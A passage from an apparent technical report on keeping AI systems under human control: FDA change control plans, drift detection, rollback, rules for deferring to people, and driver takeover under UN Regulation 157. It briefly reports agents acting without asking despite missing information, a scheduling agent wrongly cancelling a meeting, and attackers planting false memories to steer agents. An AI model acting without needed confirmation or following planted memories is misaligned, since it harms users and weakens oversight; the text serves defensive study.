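American medical regulation has gone furthest with the third policy. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to get approval for a device together with a set of future changes, described in a predetermined change control plan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to write one for AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024).

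One of the agency's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain the AI model so that it raises fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies.

In the plan's first part, the manufacturer lists a limited number of specific modifications and gives the reason for each. It states how often updates will occur and whether people or software will install them. It must also state whether every device will receive the same update or whether devices may adapt to one hospital or even one patient.

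The second part, the modification protocol, describes the method, starting with data. The manufacturer explains how it will collect new patient records, decide the correct answer for each, and keep the test records away from the engineers who train the model. Test records should generally come from different hospitals than the training records. If engineers reuse the same test set for many candidate models, they may choose one that merely suits that set, so the FDA asks how they will prevent this.

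The protocol then identifies which parts of the software may change during retraining and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, a fixed date or a detected change in the patients.

The retrained monitor must then pass a performance test, with criteria that the manufacturer fixes in advance. It must raise significantly fewer false alarms than the original, and its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) must stay within an agreed margin of the original's. As an invented example, suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is three percentage points, so the floor is 87%. A new version that detects 356 of 400 test emergencies, or 89%, fails because the 95% lower confidence limit is 86.4%. If it detected 89% of 1,600 emergencies, the lower limit would be 87.7% and it would pass.

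The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the latest version and the original. Otherwise, ten updates that each lost one point of sensitivity could all pass, leaving sensitivity ten points below the original's. If an update fails and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it must record the failure and must not release the update.

In the last part of the protocol, the manufacturer describes how it will install the updated software, revise the label, tell users what has changed and monitor the results. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for returning to an earlier version.

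The plan's third part, an impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together, including their effects on other software and hardware.

Approval covers only what the plan describes. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer finds that its retrained monitor can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission too.

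These limits make the plan more trustworthy, since a company can't choose its pass mark after seeing the results. They also make the plan much better suited to foreseeable improvements than to discoveries. The FDA will consider plans under which software installs its own updates, but it treats these plans as more complex and suggests clear boundaries on what the updates may change.

### Which rules apply, and how many devices use them

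One example is radiotherapy contouring software, which outlines organs on a scan to help clinicians decide where to aim the radiation. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared a product in GE HealthCare's MIM Contour line that the company can improve without restarting the regulatory process. "Self-updating" may mislead, because a change control plan can also cover updates that the manufacturer trains, tests and installs by hand.

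*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 FDA authorisations of AI-enabled devices between 1995 and June 2026, 977 of them since January 2023. Most of these devices probably have no change control plan, since *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans documented for only a minority of the devices authorised in 2024. The number of updates manufacturers have released under such plans would be better evidence of whether the policy works than the number of plans.

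The FDA's guidance is final, and the current edition dates from August 2025. It consists of recommendations, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law. But a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan will generally make its device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

Rules for generative AI, which produces text or images, are less settled. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use it and asked for comments. The paper doesn't change what manufacturers must do now. RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

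Other countries may follow the American approach to planned changes. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised a document on how regulators can adopt plans for such changes, as RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports. In European aviation, the third issue of EASA's concept paper is still a proposal.

### Detecting drift

A system that is never updated can still become less reliable because the conditions around it change. Engineers call this drift. A hospital may buy a scanner whose sharper images no longer resemble the training data. A new treatment may also change what a reading means, even though the readings look the same as before.

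Engineers can detect a change in the inputs immediately, but it may be harmless. Measuring errors is more informative, but the correct answers can take weeks to arrive. An airline may not learn that its agent refused a valid refund until the customer complains.

A drift alarm also has to balance false alarms against delay. Suppose an airline's agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and normally gets 1% wrong, and staff check every refund by the next morning. The table shows what happens if the airline raises an alarm whenever a day's errors reach a chosen number.

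| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if errors rise to 1.3% | Average delay if errors rise to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 errors in a day | 12 days | 3 days | Just over 1 day |
| 20 errors in a day | About 10 months | More than 3 weeks | 2 days |

With the higher threshold, the smaller rise adds more errors before the alarm sounds. It adds three a day for more than three weeks, or about 70 in all, while the larger rise adds about 20 in two days.

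A running total detects small, lasting changes better than separate daily counts. Each day the airline could update a score *S* by the rule

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 11.5)

where *x*ₜ is the day's errors and 11.5 lies halfway between the normal average of 10 and the drifted average of 13. The score tends to fall back towards zero when the error rate is normal, and to climb by about 1.5 a day after the drift. The airline still has to choose the score that triggers an alarm, so the trade-off remains.

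Clustered errors make these figures unreliable, as they do with test results. A storm that cancels a hundred flights could produce a burst of difficult refunds that triggers a false alarm.

Developers increasingly use a language model to grade another system's answers, but this grader can also drift, since its supplier may update it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses the need to separate drift in the grader from drift in the system. One simple check is to have the grader rescore the same set of old answers each week. Because the answers are fixed, a change in scores larger than the grader's usual variation means the grader has changed.

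### Retesting and rolling back

The operator should decide in advance which events require a retest, such as a drift alarm, a serious incident, a new sensor, a change of model or the passage of six months. If too many events do, the test team will be kept busy with harmless changes and staff may start to dismiss the triggers, but if too few do, the approval will rest on old evidence.

Retesting also delays good updates. If a fleet has ten failures a day and an update would halve them, a ten-day test allows 50 failures that the update would have prevented. But an operator that releases the update at once is assuming that it works, which is still in doubt for Waymo's school-bus fix. Operators can often reduce the harm from waiting by restricting the system during the test. For instance, a driverless taxi service could avoid streets near schools at pick-up times.

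A staged release limits the harm if testing has missed something. The operator installs the update on 1% of its machines first and expands only if they perform well. Rare failures take a long time to detect this way, because a small group accumulates trials slowly.

Rollback, the return to an earlier version, is quick if the operator has kept that version and everything it needs. It works well when an update is faulty but does little when the conditions the system works in have changed. If a new scanner caused the errors, the earlier version will make them too, and the operator should switch to the fallback or hand the work to people. The earlier version may also contain the fault that the update was supposed to fix, so the operator has to decide which fault is worse.

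### Changes that come from a supplier

Many companies that run AI agents don't control all the software involved. An airline may rent a language model that runs on the supplier's servers, and the supplier can change the model, its safety filters or the hardware. The airline's agent may then behave differently even though the airline has changed nothing.

Some suppliers offer dated versions that they keep unchanged until retiring them. Using one gives the airline time to test its replacement, but only until the retirement date. A contract can require notice of other changes. The airline can also run a fixed set of test tasks every day to detect unannounced changes. If the agent normally passes 90% of 200 tasks, its daily score will vary by about two points by chance, so a drop to 88% on one day is weak evidence of a change. A drop that lasts for weeks would justify a retest.

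A change in a tool can matter as much as a change in the model. If a booking system starts reporting fares in cents instead of dollars, an unchanged agent could refund 100 times too much. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no single component seems to have failed. Documents and tools therefore need version records, as models do.

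Stored memory is harder to manage because the agent may change it every day. Testers should run the agent with realistic old memories, including false and outdated ones. Attackers can also plant false memories through ordinary requests, and Pan and colleagues cite this as a way to steer an agent's later actions.

For agents that alter their own settings, one proposal is to treat every lasting change as a new version that needs fresh approval, with independent checks and a person's confirmation when the consequences are serious. That would be excessive for a customer's seat preference but sensible for a remembered rule such as "this customer doesn't need an identity check". The operator should record where each memory came from and be able to restore an earlier copy. Otherwise, if the rule is false, rolling back the model would leave it in memory, and the older version would skip the identity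 check too.

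## Deciding when control should pass

Even after a version of a system is approved to run, there are thousands of decisions it could either make itself or pass to a person. A switching rule is the condition that determines when control passes. The care robot's 30-second wait before it calls an ambulance is a simple example. Engineers can justify such rules better by comparing the likely consequences of each choice.

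### A basic rule

Suppose a wrong decision costs $1,000, whether a person or a machine makes it. The person is wrong 2% of the time, and waiting for their answer costs $10. If the machine has a probability *m* of being wrong, the expected loss (the average over many such decisions) is $1,000*m* when it decides alone and 0.02 × $1,000 + $10 = $30 when it asks the person. The machine should therefore ask when *m* is above 3%. At 2.5%, it is more likely than the person to be wrong but should still decide alone, because asking would reduce the expected loss from errors by only $5 and the wait costs $10.

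Now let the person be unavailable 20% of the time. When no answer comes, the machine uses a fallback that costs 100, such as stopping and leaving the job undone. The expected loss from asking becomes 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 + 10 = 46, so the threshold rises to 4.6%. In general, the machine should ask when

*mL* > *rqL* + (1 − *r*)*F* + *D*

where *L* is the cost of an error, *r* the chance that the person responds, *q* the person's error rate, *F* the cost of the fallback and *D* the cost of delay.

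The probability *m* has to describe the decision at hand, because an average error rate can hide the cases worth passing on. Under this rule, a machine that is wrong 1% of the time overall would never pass on a decision, and its average loss would be 10 per decision. But it might be wrong in only 0.1% of easy cases and in 9.1% of hard ones, which make up a tenth of the total. If it can tell them apart and passes on only the hard ones, its average loss falls to 5.5.

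### Planning for no answer

A machine that asks and gets no answer can also make the decision itself. With the same figures, this approach costs 26 + 200*m*, which is less than the 1,000*m* cost of deciding without asking once *m* exceeds 3.25%. Above 10%, the machine's own decision would cost more than the fallback, so it should ask and then use the fallback if no answer comes.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) calls a plan for passing control between a person and an agent a transfer-of-control strategy. For example, the strategy written H(5)A gives the person five minutes to decide, then lets the agent decide. A strategy can also include actions that allow more time for the decision, such as postponing a meeting.

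Their work grew out of failures in Electric Elves, a system at the University of Southern California that gave each researcher a software agent, called Friday, to reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for talks and order lunch. In the first version, a Friday that had learned to ask its user would wait indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team then limited the wait to five minutes, but when the limit expired, one Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another Friday, following a rule it had learned, postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

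The replacement compared whole plans in advance. For a plan that asks a person and returns the decision to the machine at time *T*, the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*)[*Q*ₚ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + [*Q*ₘ − *W*(*T*)] ∫_T^∞ *P*(*t*) d*t*

Here *P*(*t*) is the likelihood of an answer at each moment, *W*(*t*) is the value lost by waiting until then, and *Q*ₚ and *Q*ₘ are the values of the person's and the machine's decisions. The first term covers the case where an answer arrives in time, and the second covers the case where none does. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding alone was worth 14.8 in the model, asking and waiting indefinitely was worth −277, and asking and then deciding was worth 41.9. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was worth no more than deciding alone.

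A time limit is not always sensible. Suppose the delay cost of 10 comes from an average wait of five minutes at 2 per minute, and the person is equally likely to answer in each minute, however long they have been silent. After ten minutes of silence, the expected further wait is still five minutes, so if it was right to ask, it is still right to wait. Scerri and colleagues show that under such conditions the machine should leave the decision with the person indefinitely. Taking it back makes sense if the delay cost per minute rises, as when colleagues arrive for the meeting, or if silence suggests that the person is away. If the chance of absence was 20% at the start, ten minutes of silence raise it to 65%.

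Between June and December 2000, the system monitored nearly 700 meetings for ten users. For most users, about half the meetings were rescheduled, and the Fridays usually made at least half of those changes by themselves. The new version never repeated the earlier disasters. This is better evidence than most switching rules have, but the users belonged to the group that built the system, and there was no comparison group. The model also treated any answer from a user as correct.

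In separate experiments, the team varied the penalty for rescheduling and found that Friday asked for input most often when the penalty was moderate. When it was low, a mistake did little harm, and when it was very high, Friday could safely leave the meeting where it was.

### Learning when to defer

Scerri and colleagues had to estimate how well each party decides, whereas learning to defer infers this from data. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with the central idea of including the expert's decisions in the loss that training minimises. If the machine keeps a case, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer. If it defers, the loss is a consultation penalty, plus 1 if the expert is wrong. With a penalty of 0.05, deferring is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of error by more than five percentage points. The total loss jumps as cases move between machine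 and expert, so developers train the system on a smoother substitute.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested a method of this kind on photographs labelled by people, treating three groups of labels as three experts. It had a lower total cost and higher accuracy than its baseline, and it sent images to the more suitable experts instead of spreading them evenly. Because the labels were already recorded, the test could not show how the method copes when experts are tired or unavailable. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis assumes labelled examples with recorded expert answers and unchanging conditions, and leaves out limits on the experts' availability. Collecting experts' answers is also expensive, so *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) works within a budget for consulting them during training.

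Selective prediction needs no data about the person, because the machine answers when its own confidence is above a threshold and otherwise withholds its answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a language agent that answers directly when its confidence is above a threshold chosen on a small set of examples, and otherwise uses its tools. This assumes that the agent is usually more confident when it is right, and that new cases resemble the examples. A small set is also only weak evidence that answers above the threshold are reliable. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer needs about 100 such answers, all correct, to show that fewer than 3% are wrong. Those answers must come from examples that were not used to choose the threshold. Selective prediction also does not account for who receives a withheld case, so it can pass a decision to someone more likely than the machine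 to get it wrong.

### Adapting to the operator's workload

Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does according to the person's condition. The basic rule shows why this can help. If a busy person errs 6% of the time instead of 2%, and the loss from delay is 20 instead of 10, the threshold for an available person rises from 3% to 8%. A machine with a 5% chance of error should therefore pass the decision to the person when they are calm and decide alone when they are busy. However, bad weather or heavy traffic may make the machine less reliable at the same time, so the system needs to update both the person's and the machine's error rates.

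In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) propose a way to work out during design what the machine needs to know. They reduce the behaviour of a psychological driver simulation to a small number of states, then search for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the modelled driver does. If no strategy exists, the designers must refine the driver model or change what the automation can do. The method assumes that the machine can detect the driver's condition from signs such as gaze direction.

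The guarantee covers only drivers who behave as the model describes. Hajnorouzi and colleagues demonstrated the approach in a simplified driving scenario with a simulated driver, and had not yet applied their procedure for correcting the model when it misses something.

### A theorem on switching authority

Switching control can take time and effort, because a person has to break off other work and catch up with the situation. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) include this burden in a model called Flip-Team. The person and the machine share one goal, and exactly one of them has control at each step.

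The machine can take control from the person only if both agree. The person can try to override the machine without its agreement, and the attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If the machine also requests the transfer, the transfer always succeeds.

Let Δ be the future cost saved by having the person in control instead of the machine. Switching costs the person *h* and the machine *a*. An attempted override costs *h* and saves Δ with probability *p*, so it beats doing nothing when Δ ≥ *h*/*p*. An agreed transfer costs *a* more but is certain to succeed. The override is the cheaper of the two as long as (1 − *p*)Δ ≤ *a*, or Δ ≤ *a*/(1 − *p*). Both conditions can hold only if

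*p* ≥ *h*/(*h* + *a*)

With *h* = 30 and *a* = 20, this threshold is 0.6. If *p* is 0.7, the machine should keep control when Δ is below about 43, the person should override when Δ is between 43 and 67, and the two should agree on a transfer when Δ is above 67. If *p* is below 0.6, a lone override is never the best choice, so the transfer depends on the machine requesting it.

The theorem as printed is wrong in this last case. An agreed transfer costs 50 in total, so it is worthwhile only when Δ is above 50. Under the printed conditions with *p* at 0.3, the team would transfer control whenever Δ is above about 29, so at Δ = 40 it would incur a cost of 50 to save 40.

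Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) descending to a set altitude over three seconds. A second control program, which was faster but had a higher usage cost, stood in for the human. Over 1,000 simulated descents, Flip-Team had an average cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the simulated human always had control and 45.6 when the machine did. A simpler rule that switched whenever the tracking error crossed a limit had an average cost of 55.3. Flip-Team's reductions relative to the two single controllers are 6% and 11%, although the paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute the simpler rule's poor result to unnecessary transitions, but that rule switched less often than Flip-Team (0.92 times per descent against 1.8), so the problem was probably its timing.

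Using the rule with real people requires an estimate of *p*. The paper proposes dividing the number of overrides by the number of chances to override. But an alert supervisor who is satisfied with a faultless machine never intervenes, and so would get an estimate of zero, the same as a supervisor who never pays attention. Staged faults would give a better estimate, because the person ought to intervene in every one.

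### A game without an override

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) gives the person less power. At each step the machine chooses to act or ask, and at the same time the person chooses to trust or oversee. Oversight takes effect only if the machine has asked. This describes an agent that works too fast for anyone to interrupt, whereas Flip-Team describes a vehicle with a working override.

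The main theorem gives conditions under which the machine cannot gain at the person's expense by acting alone. A single shared function must track what each party gains by changing its own behaviour, and the person must not benefit merely from being asked. Designers can satisfy both conditions by giving the two parties the same reward, but then the result is almost automatic, since whatever benefits one benefits the other. In practice, it is difficult to write a reward that matches what the person wants.

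The experiments used such a shared reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. In a grid with patches of lava, the machine and a simulated overseer learned to avoid every patch, with interventions at about 28% of steps. Overman and Bayati then trained two language models, one as the agent and one as the human, on 114 scenarios involving tools such as email and smart locks, and tested them on 30 others. The agent asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. This shows that two programs can learn when to coordinate, but it is weaker evidence about people, because asking an attentive overseer always led to a safe step in these scenarios.

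### How the rules fail

All these rules can fail when the machine is overconfident. If it estimates a 2% chance of error when the true chance is 10%, it decides alone at an expected cost of 100, although asking would have cost 46. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) gave agents uninterpretable task descriptions and the option of asking for clarification. Some agents acted without asking, in some responses after acknowledging that information was missing. A separate program can catch the simplest cases, for example by requiring a question whenever the booking number is blank.

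Estimates of the person's error rate can be just as wrong. A 2% rate measured on ordinary cases may not apply to the cases a machine passes on, because those tend to be harder. If the person errs on 8% of them, asking costs 94 instead of 46, and a machine with a 6% chance of error should have decided alone. People also improve with practice and decline with fatigue. Researchers have begun to address these changes in work such as *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026). Operators can keep the estimate current by including some cases with known answers among the real ones.

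When the machine's estimated error rate stays near a threshold, control may pass rapidly back and forth, as it can with a run-time monitor. Switching costs help to prevent this. In the Flip-Team example with *p* at 0.7, the person takes over when that would save at least 43, but gives control back only when that would save at least 50. In a simulated example in *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025), an earlier version with the same conditions, the recommended policy still jumped between choices early in the run when *p* was 0.55. That was below the threshold of 0.64, so the error in the conditions for low *p* may be the cause.

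A rule that works for one machine can also overload a person who handles requests from many. If requests take five minutes each on average, a person can answer at most 12 an hour. For requests that arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives the following delays, with a penalty of 2 for each minute. The figures assume the person is always available and errs 2% of the time.

| Requests per hour | Average time to an answer | Cost of delay | Threshold for asking |
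|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 20 | 4% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 60 | 8% |
| 11 | 60 minutes | 120 | 14% |

Going from 10 requests an hour to 11 doubles everyone's wait. A fixed 3% threshold would keep adding to the queue, but one that rises with the queue would reduce the number of requests. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this situation, in which the downside of deferring depends on how busy the experts are. The system in that paper also gets answers late and only for the cases it deferred, so it learns little about its mistakes on the cases it kept.

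Making fewer requests does not guarantee useful answers. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that passing a decision to a person is ineffective if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

### When a software agent should act, ask or stop

During one task, a software agent may have to decide dozens of times whether control should pass. Mirsky and colleagues argue that models for making this decision must account for uncertain tool results, whether actions can be undone, permissions, and whether a person is available.

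An airline's agent is about to cancel a booking. As before, an uncorrected mistake costs 1,000, an employee errs 2% of the time and is unavailable 20% of the time, the delay costs 10, and stopping costs 100. If the airline can restore a cancelled booking for 20 and someone notices 90% of mistakes in time, the average cost of a mistake falls to 118. If the tool for restoring bookings fails half the time, the average rises to 559.

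| Situation | Act | Ask | Stop | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of error, irreversible | 20 | 46 | 100 | Act |
| 8% chance of error, irreversible | 80 | 46 | 100 | Ask |
| 8% chance of error, reversible | 9 | 32 | 100 | Act |
| 8% chance of error, but restoring fails half the time | 45 | 39 | 100 | Ask |
| 15% chance of error, irreversible, and the employee errs 12% of the time | 150 | 126 | 100 | Stop |

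The third and fourth rows differ only in whether the restoring tool works. Developers should therefore test an undo function as carefully as the action it reverses.

Sometimes the agent should look something up instead of asking. If the cancellation tool times out, the agent doesn't know whether the booking still exists, and trying again might issue a second refund. It should check the booking system, because the customer can't settle this. But if the customer has two flights on Thursday and asks to cancel "my Thursday flight", only the customer can say which one. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) presents an agent that separates uncertainty about the user's goal from uncertainty about the world, then chooses to clarify, verify or act. The prompts in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) use a simpler rule, in which the agent rates its uncertainty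 about the request from 0 to 1 and must ask if the rating reaches a set value. An overconfident agent can rate its uncertainty too low and fail to ask.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, measured the results of the alternatives directly. They saved a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried each permitted kind of action from the same starting state: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. The agent then finished the task. This gave 3,115 outcomes, which they scored as

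success − λ × interaction cost − η × critical error

where λ and η set the weight of each penalty, and a critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorisation. Critical errors followed 4.3% of the questions, so asking once did not make the rest of the task safe.

A small controller learned from these outcomes to choose the agent's next kind of action. It raised one agent's overall benchmark score by up to 0.0575. The benefit depended on how often the controller intervened, because its training data showed the effect of one intervention, not of repeated ones. Liu and colleagues therefore return control to the agent once the controller has proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. They compared five ways of limiting intervention, and only this one still helped after they reweighted the results by type of task. They ran each alternative only once when collecting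 the controller's training data, so luck affected some of the scores.

Because all these estimates can be wrong, a switching rule should operate inside fixed limits. Users of Electric Elves could forbid a Friday from acting alone in chosen situations, such as the last five minutes before a meeting, whatever it calculated. The $50 limit on an airline agent's refunds works the same way. Above that amount, the agent may only ask or stop, however confident it is.

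## Passing control from the machine to a person

A switching rule can pass a decision to the right person and still cause an accident if that person doesn't have time to take over. An airline's AI agent can leave a booking untouched while an employee reads the file, but a car on a motorway travels 30 metres every second while its driver looks up from a book. The car's designers therefore have to work out how much time a transfer needs and how early the car must alert the driver.

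### A time budget

Suppose a car is driving itself at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards roadworks that close its lane, and the driver must take over and steer into the next lane. The table lists the steps in this transfer of control, with invented times for a driver who was reading.

| Step | The step ends when | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the limit | The car concludes that it can't continue | 0.5 s | 15 m |
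| Alert | The driver notices the request and looks up | 1 s | 30 m |
| Regain awareness | The driver has found the closed lane and the surrounding traffic | 3 s | 90 m |
| Decide | The driver chooses to change lanes | 1 s | 30 m |
| Act | The driver takes the wheel and starts to steer | 1 s | 30 m |
| Confirm | The car releases the steering and shows that it has done so | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Complete the manoeuvre | The car is in the open lane | 3 s | 90 m |
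| Total | | 10 s | 300 m |

A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 300 m in ten seconds, so it has to recognise the problem 300 m ahead. Some drivers save time by reaching for the wheel while they look at the road. Others take longer to understand what they see, and heavy traffic may leave them no gap to move into.

The budget must also leave time for the fallback if nobody responds. A car braking from 30 m/s at 4 m/s² needs 112.5 m to stop. The car takes half a second to detect the roadworks and is 285 m from them when it issues the request, so it can wait 5.75 seconds before it must brake. The driver in the table starts to steer 6 seconds after the request, a quarter of a second after the car must start braking.

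In general, a car that waits *T* seconds at speed *v* and then brakes at a rate *a* needs a distance of

*d* = *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*)

To wait ten seconds at its current speed and then stop, this car would have to issue the request 412.5 m before the roadworks. Slowing by 1 m/s every second during the wait reduces that distance to 300 m and still gives the driver the full ten seconds. The car covers 250 m during the wait, is then moving at 20 m/s, and stops in another 50 m.

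### How quickly drivers respond

Researchers usually measure takeover time, which runs from the takeover request or a critical event on the road to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. This measure leaves out detection, confirmation and the manoeuvre itself. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

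Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, so a designer who allowed 2.72 seconds would be misreading that figure. In the slowest condition, participants had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. Within individual studies, a larger time budget lengthened the average takeover by 1.35 seconds. Drivers used the extra time to check their mirrors and adjust their seating position, so a longer takeover time can be a good sign.

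Other comparisons within studies show what slows drivers down or speeds them up.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device in the hand | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 s longer |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | 0.29 s longer |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s shorter |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s shorter |

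The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers react more slowly but drive more cautiously.

Practice makes laboratory results look better than real ones, because most of the studies tested each participant several times. Simulators may bias the results the other way, because a volunteer who can't get hurt has less reason to rush. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, so the direction of each effect is more trustworthy than its size in seconds.

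### The slowest drivers

An average also hides the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Suppose takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds, and follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. About one driver in 1,000 would then take longer than ten seconds. With the same average but a standard deviation of 2 seconds, about one in 100 would.

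Zhang and colleagues found that the average and standard deviation of drivers' takeover times tend to rise together, so a condition that slows the typical driver probably also produces more very slow ones. They warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe to allow, since accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

Many studies also leave out the drivers who matter most, those who respond slowly or not at all. If two of 20 drivers never respond and the other 18 take 2.5 seconds on average, the reported mean is 2.5 seconds. A short time budget also removes slow responses, because a driver with seven seconds before a collision can't record a takeover time of nine. Researchers should report how many drivers failed to respond, and give each driver's time as well as the average.

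### Fast responses can be bad ones

Takeover time doesn't measure how safely a driver takes control. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second and swerves into another car has a shorter takeover time than one who checks the mirrors first. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Measures of takeover quality include the hardest braking, the strongest sideways acceleration and the shortest time to collision, which is how soon two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course.

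A person sometimes has to take control without any request from the system. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 drivers in a simulator overtook slower traffic on a two-way road while an automated system helped to steer. In every automated trial, the system steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected the rider. It gave no warning, so the driver had to notice and correct the error.

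The researchers compared two ways for a driver and a system to share control of the steering. In one, both applied force to the wheel throughout. In the other, the system stopped steering when the driver pushed hard enough, and gradually resumed once the driver had eased off for more than a second. The more the driver's steering conflicted with the system's, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. Drivers also disliked a wheel that resisted them. A car can therefore make a takeover harder if it keeps steering along its planned path while the driver corrects it.

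George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary. The participants were 23 to 36 years old, controlled only the steering, and knew beforehand that the system might cause collisions. An unsuspecting driver would probably take longer to notice the error.

### What United Nations rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) makes the sequence a legal requirement for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The regulation calls a handover request a "transition demand", and the car must keep driving while it waits for the driver to respond.

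| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and suspends films and other entertainment on its own screens |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthens the warning and adds one the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |

In a minimum-risk manoeuvre, the car stops itself with its hazard lights on, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². If it can change lanes by itself, it should head for the safest stopping place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. The driver can take over at any point during the manoeuvre, and afterwards the car may not move off without the driver's input.

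For a planned event, such as leaving the motorway, the car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can stop before that point if nobody responds. At 30 m/s, this requires the 412.5 m calculated above, unless the car slows down while it waits. For an unexpected event, the car must ask as soon as it detects the event. After a severe failure, it may start the minimum-risk manoeuvre immediately.

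A driver gets the full ten seconds to take over only when the car can keep driving safely for that long. An obstacle may leave less time. The regulation requires a car travelling at 110 km/h to detect objects at least 110 m ahead, a distance it covers in 3.6 seconds. Braking at 5 m/s² from that speed takes about 93 m, so the car has enough room to stop by itself, with a small margin. The regulation therefore makes the car responsible for emergency braking and evasion.

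The car must also check that the driver is available before a handover is needed. It issues a handover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and if nothing changes within 15 seconds, it issues a handover request. A driver who falls asleep could therefore go 55 seconds before the car starts to stop, even if it does so as early as the ten-second rule allows. This delay is acceptable only because the car can still drive itself in the meantime.

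These signs indicate that a driver is awake, but a driver who is absorbed in a message can still blink normally. The rule on entertainment has a similar gap. The car can switch off its own screen but not the phone in the driver's hand, and holding a device was among the conditions that slowed drivers most in the meta-analysis.

### What the person needs to be told

The regulation requires a takeover request to include a picture of hands on a steering wheel, which makes clear what the driver should do. A written explanation is optional. The picture may be enough on an empty road, but a driver approaching a closed lane also needs to know which lane is closed. Zhang and colleagues found that signals showing the direction of a hazard did not shorten takeover times, though they note that these signals could still improve the driver's understanding and the quality of the takeover.

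The explanation matters even more when a software agent passes on a half-finished task. An employee who takes over a refund needs to know which payments the agent has already made, what it could not confirm and which steps are irreversible. Without that information, the employee may pay the customer twice. As a simple fallback, the agent can usually leave the refund unpaid, which gives the employee minutes instead of seconds to read the explanation.

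At the end of a transfer, both sides have to agree on who has control. To end a handover request under Regulation 157, the driver must either override the car with a definite input while holding the wheel, or hold the wheel while the car confirms that they are looking at the road or mirrors. A light touch on the wheel is not enough. The car then signals that the system is off. It must not switch automatically to another function that keeps steering or controlling speed, since such a switch could leave the driver unsure how much the car was still doing.

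### What changed in 2026

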